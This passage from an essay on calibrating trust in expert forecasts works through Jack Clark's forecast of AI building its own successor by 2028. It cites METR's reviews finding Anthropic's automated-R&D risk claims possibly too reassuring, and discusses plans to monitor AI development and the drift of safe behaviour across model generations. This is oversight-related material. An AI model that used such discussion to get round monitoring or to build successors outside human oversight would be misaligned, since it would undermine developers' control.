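A listener can also correct for a bias that the expert has already removed. If she says, "My team thinks 2026, but we are always late, so I'd say 2028," she has already added two years for delays. The listener should check whether her past public dates included a similar allowance. If they did and were still two years early, he should add another two years.

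A prior can also include a discount for experts' optimism. Someone who chose 2036 because "these people always exaggerate" has already applied that discount, so if he then corrects the expert's date for optimism, he counts it twice. The prior should be based on how long similar milestones take, not on a reaction to the people who predict them.

### Choosing the weight after hearing the forecast

A listener who decides how much to trust an expert after hearing her forecast will probably give her more weight if she agrees with him. In Yaniv's experiments, people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* found that people hearing from groups of advisers also heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own. Someone who does this can hear many experts disagree with him and hardly change his mind.

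Suppose two listeners both start at 2036 and hear the same corrected date of 2030. The one who expected slow progress decides the expert is a salesperson and gives her a weight of 0.2, so he moves to 2034.8. The one who hoped for fast progress remembers the expert's prizes, gives her a weight of 0.9 and moves to 2030.6. Their different weights leave them more than four years apart.

A large gap between the forecast and the prior can still be informative. In the example, the standard deviation of the gap between the prior and the corrected date is 7 years, the square root of 36 + 9 + 4. A gap of 6 years is therefore unremarkable and gives no reason to change the weight. A gap of 20 years would suggest that either the listener or the expert is much less accurate than the listener assumed. It wouldn't show which, so the listener would have to widen both his own prior and his estimate of the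 expert's error.

It is safest for the listener to write down the prior, the slippage and the weight before looking at the forecast. If he has already seen it in a headline, he can ask what weight he would have given the same expert, with the same record and interests, if she had said 2045. If that weight is different, he should look for a fact about her that explains why. If he can't find one, he should use the same weight for both dates.

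## A worked example: Jack Clark's forecast of AI that builds its successor

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast that AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That date is still two years away, so anyone who has to plan around the forecast needs their own probability that it will come true. They will have to guess several of the inputs, so the result illustrates the method rather than giving the correct probability.

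### What Clark forecast

Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 455* that he doesn't expect AI that builds its successor in 2026 and that, if pushed for "a 2027 probability", he would say 30%. The 30% therefore covers the period up to the end of December 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his odds as 30% "by 2027", which could be misread as before 2027 begins, and 60% by the end of 2028. If 2027 ends without the event, the two figures imply a chance of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, for 2028.

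Early in the essay, Clark forecasts a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end he forecasts a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing a system that would make a better version of itself "completely autonomously" if someone told it to. All three descriptions are about what a system can do, so the forecast could come true even if no company lets a model try.

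Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it. But their definition, unlike Clark's, requires AI to match human researchers at equal cost. Clark thinks even uncreative systems could improve themselves, only more slowly. A model that slowly and expensively produced a slightly better successor would satisfy Clark's wording but not theirs.

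The listener could settle the forecast with these criteria:

1. The model is at the frontier, and its successor beats it across a broad set of tests by more than the margin of error. Smaller models don't count, because Clark expects a proof of concept with those sooner.
2. People may give the instruction, provide the computers and run safety checks. They may not choose research directions, select data, write or repair code, or interpret experiments.
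3. Either the model does the whole job, or outside evaluators with access to the company's records conclude that it could. The company's word isn't enough.
4. The ability must exist by 31 December 2028, but the evidence can come out until the end of June 2029.

The third criterion matters a lot. If the listener required a complete run checked by outsiders, and thought only half of the companies with such a model would carry one out in time, he would have to halve his final probability.

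### What Clark can see, and his stakes

Clark heads the Anthropic Institute, which published *When AI builds itself*. He can presumably see unreleased models and computing plans, and talk to the people who run the experiments. But he writes that he reasons mainly from public information, and most of his evidence is scores that anyone can look up. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

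Clark has also publicly explained his reason for not expecting the event in 2027. He thinks AI research needs some creativity, and AI had shown little of it. When mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, they got 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting.

The listener therefore has access to much of what Clark knew. Any unreleased results Clark had seen in May were seven months old by December and had lost most of their value for forecasting.

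As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark presumably has a financial interest in early dates. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company also planned to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement. Clark says he holds his view reluctantly, which may be true but is hard to check.

But Anthropic has twice been more reassuring about automated research than METR thought the evidence allowed. The company's early-warning line is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models hadn't reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion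 that the risk from automated research was very low. A company that gains from predicting fast progress can also gain from denying that it has crossed a line that commits it to expensive precautions.

### A prior without Clark

The closest outside forecasts come from a pilot study by Cunningham and colleagues, which METR published in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would become three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance.

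A threefold speedup in research is a different event from the one Clark forecasts. Research could go three times as fast with people still in charge, and a model could build its successor too slowly to speed up research that much. "By 2029" is also as ambiguous as "by 2027".

The listener can get a second estimate from a measured trend. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. In the figures Clark cites, this length rose from 40 minutes in 2024 to about 6 hours in 2025, doubling roughly every four months, and reached about 12 hours with a model released in February 2026. The listener then has to decide what length of task corresponds to building a frontier model.

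- If it is 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person, the trend needs 6.4 more doublings and arrives in spring 2028.
- If it is 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people, it needs 14 doublings and arrives in autumn 2030.

The end of 2028 falls in the earlier part of that range, and the trend could slow. Succeeding half the time also isn't enough for a job in which one undetected mistake can waste an expensive training run. But experts and superforecasters have both underestimated AI's recent progress on tests. The listener therefore takes the experts' 20% as his prior instead of an average of the two groups.

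### How much of AI research is automated

Much of the best evidence came out after Clark's essay. The companies' figures are large but hard to interpret. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not what the AI achieves, and the share may have started out tiny. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that date is a goal.

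Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step well is part of what a model would need to build its successor. But Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet" on full autonomy.

The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. Scores for Anthropic's models, including three it hadn't released, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot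 of uncertainty.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. METR saw nothing that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

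Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

A speed-up in research shows that AI is taking over parts of the work, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do the rest. Readers can easily mistake faster research for greater autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But suppose AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest as before. Research would go twice as fast, and every project would still need people. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times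 as fast, and people would still have to do the other 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model it can if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high, after a rise of 16 points. Even that gain works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4), short of the 15% required.

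The return may be rising. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's best internal model in October felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points, so this doubling would reach the threshold if the new model were less than five points better than Mythos 5. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because staff gave quick answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

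The model is only indirect evidence about Clark's forecast, since progress could accelerate without full automation, or AI could do all the research and still run into a shortage of computing power. The paper is also not independent of METR's assessment, because its lead author works at METR.

If Clark's event is coming by the end of 2028, the listener would give perhaps an 80% probability to a clear AI-driven speed-up by late 2026. If it isn't, he would give perhaps 40%, because better research assistants could still have produced one. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of 2, which would double the listener's odds that the event is coming. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 also weaken Clark's worry about creativity, but proofs are unusually easy to check, and Clark had warned that mathematics might be a special case. Clark may also have known about part of the speed-up in May, which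 is a reason not to go above 2.

### Correcting Clark's 60%

The listener has no graded record of Clark's forecasts, so he uses the record of similar forecasters. When technology leaders predict what AI models will do, the milestones have tended to take between one and three times as long as they said. The listener chooses a factor of 1.6, near the geometric mean of that range. The end of 2028 is 32 months after Clark's essay, and dividing by 1.6 gives 20 months, which is the end of 2027. Clark gave a 30% probability for that date, so the listener's corrected probability for the end of 2028 is 30%.

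One check is the base rate for technology forecasts one to five years ahead, about a third of which seem to have come true by their date. That rate fits this case better than the 11% for cultured meat or the 13% for clinical trials finishing on time, because any laboratory could make Clark's forecast come true, without a new kind of factory or a regulator's approval. Most of the technology forecasters said that something would happen, whereas Clark gave his forecast only a 60% chance, so the true probability might be slightly below a third.

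### The calculation

1. The prior is 20% and Clark's corrected figure is 30%.
2. The listener can't tell whether Clark or the outsiders are more accurate, so he gives Clark a weight of 0.5. Halfway between the two figures in log-odds is about 25%.
3. Neither figure includes the evidence published since May. Doubling the odds for it gives 40%.

That 40% applies only if nobody deliberately slows progress. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Clark's probability rises from 30% to 60% during 2028, or 2.5 points a month, so a two-week pause at every laboratory would lower his end-of-2028 figure by only about one point. A one-year delay at all the leading developers would lower it to 30%.

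Google DeepMind also supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. If the listener gives a year-long slowdown a 30% chance and assumes it would halve his 40% probability, his new estimate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20%, or 34%.

Clark stated no such condition, so his forecast would still count as wrong if a slowdown caused the miss. If the listener thinks that Clark and the outside forecasters had already allowed for a slowdown, he should skip this step and stay at 40%.

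### Trusting and sceptical inputs

The last column of the table shows how much the 34% changes when one input moves from its sceptical value to its trusting value and the others stay the same.

| Input | Sceptical | Central | Trusting | Result if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 8% | 20% | 35% | 24–42% |
| Clark's 60% after correction | 10% | 30% | 60% | 21–47% |
| Weight on Clark | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 31–36% |
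| Likelihood ratio of the evidence since May | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 24–42% |
| Chance of a year-long slowdown | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30–38% |
| **Probability by the end of 2028** | **7%** | **34%** | **74%** | |

The sceptic assumes that milestones take three times as long as Clark says, so the sceptic's probability for the end of 2028 is the one Clark would give for early 2027. Clark gave no figure for early 2027, so the 10% is a guess at what he would have said. The trusting listener makes no correction, and ends up above Clark's 60% because he adds evidence that came out after Clark's essay.

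The correction to Clark's figure changes the answer most. The weight changes it least, because his corrected figure is only ten points above the prior. Without the correction, the same change in weight would move the result from 37% to 56%. Clark's forecast raised the listener's estimate by only about six points, from 28%.

### What to watch during 2027

The listener can decide now how he would respond to new evidence. For each result that might appear by the end of 2027, he guesses how likely it would be if the milestone were coming by the end of 2028, and how likely if it weren't.

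| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance if the milestone is coming | Chance if it isn't | Estimate if the result appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches human developers on PostTrainBench | 95% | 80% | 38% | 11% |
| AI builds a better successor to a small model without help, and outsiders confirm it | 75% | 30% | 56% | 15% |
| Outside reviewers find progress at least four times as fast as before October 2025 | 50% | 15% | 63% | 23% |
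| Outside reviewers find AI making the most important contributions to training on its own | 60% | 15% | 67% | 19% |

PostTrainBench tests how well AI can improve small open models through further training. In spring 2026 the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the human developers' versions. AI systems have quickly passed most benchmarks like this, so a pass in 2027 would hardly change the estimate, while a failure would be a real surprise. Clark himself expected the second result within a year or two of May 2026.

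The four results overlap, so if two of them come from the same new model, the listener should use the stronger one and add little for the other.

He should also watch for an agreement to slow down that covers every leading developer and that outsiders can verify. If one looked certain to delay them all by a year, his estimate would fall to about 20%. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. Since Anthropic chooses what to publish, the listener should revise his estimate much more if the report includes evidence that METR had to leave out.

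### Preparing for an event one thinks unlikely

At 34%, the listener thinks the milestone probably won't arrive by the end of 2028. He may still have good reason to prepare for it, because whether to prepare also depends on what preparation costs and what it prevents. It is worth paying for if

probability × loss prevented > cost of preparing

Suppose a government agency could spend $2 million on training inspectors to oversee AI-run research, and this would prevent $25 million of harm if the milestone arrived. The training is worthwhile if the probability of the milestone is above 2 ÷ 25, or 8%. The listener's 34% is well above that threshold, and the sceptic's 7% is just below it.

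A company with the same forecast could reasonably decide to change nothing. Suppose it is considering cancelling a long research project that AI might make worthless. Cancelling would save $8 million if the milestone arrived by the end of 2028 and lose $10 million if it didn't, so the company should cancel only if the probability is above 10 ÷ 18, or 56%. With a forecast of 34%, it should keep the project, though it would cancel if it adopted Clark's 60%.

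The harm could be much larger than in the agency's case. Clark points out that if each model passes on safe behaviour with 99.9% accuracy, the accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations. Someone who fears that outcome may feel pressure to call the milestone likely so that others take the danger seriously. But if the loss is large enough, a 10% probability is enough to justify the expense. Raising the estimate to win support would also distort other decisions, such as the company's.

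Precautions can also be tied to something easier to measure than full automation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches the early-warning line. People who disagree about Clark's 60% estimate can still agree on what should be in place when the pace of research doubles, which METR thinks may already have happened.
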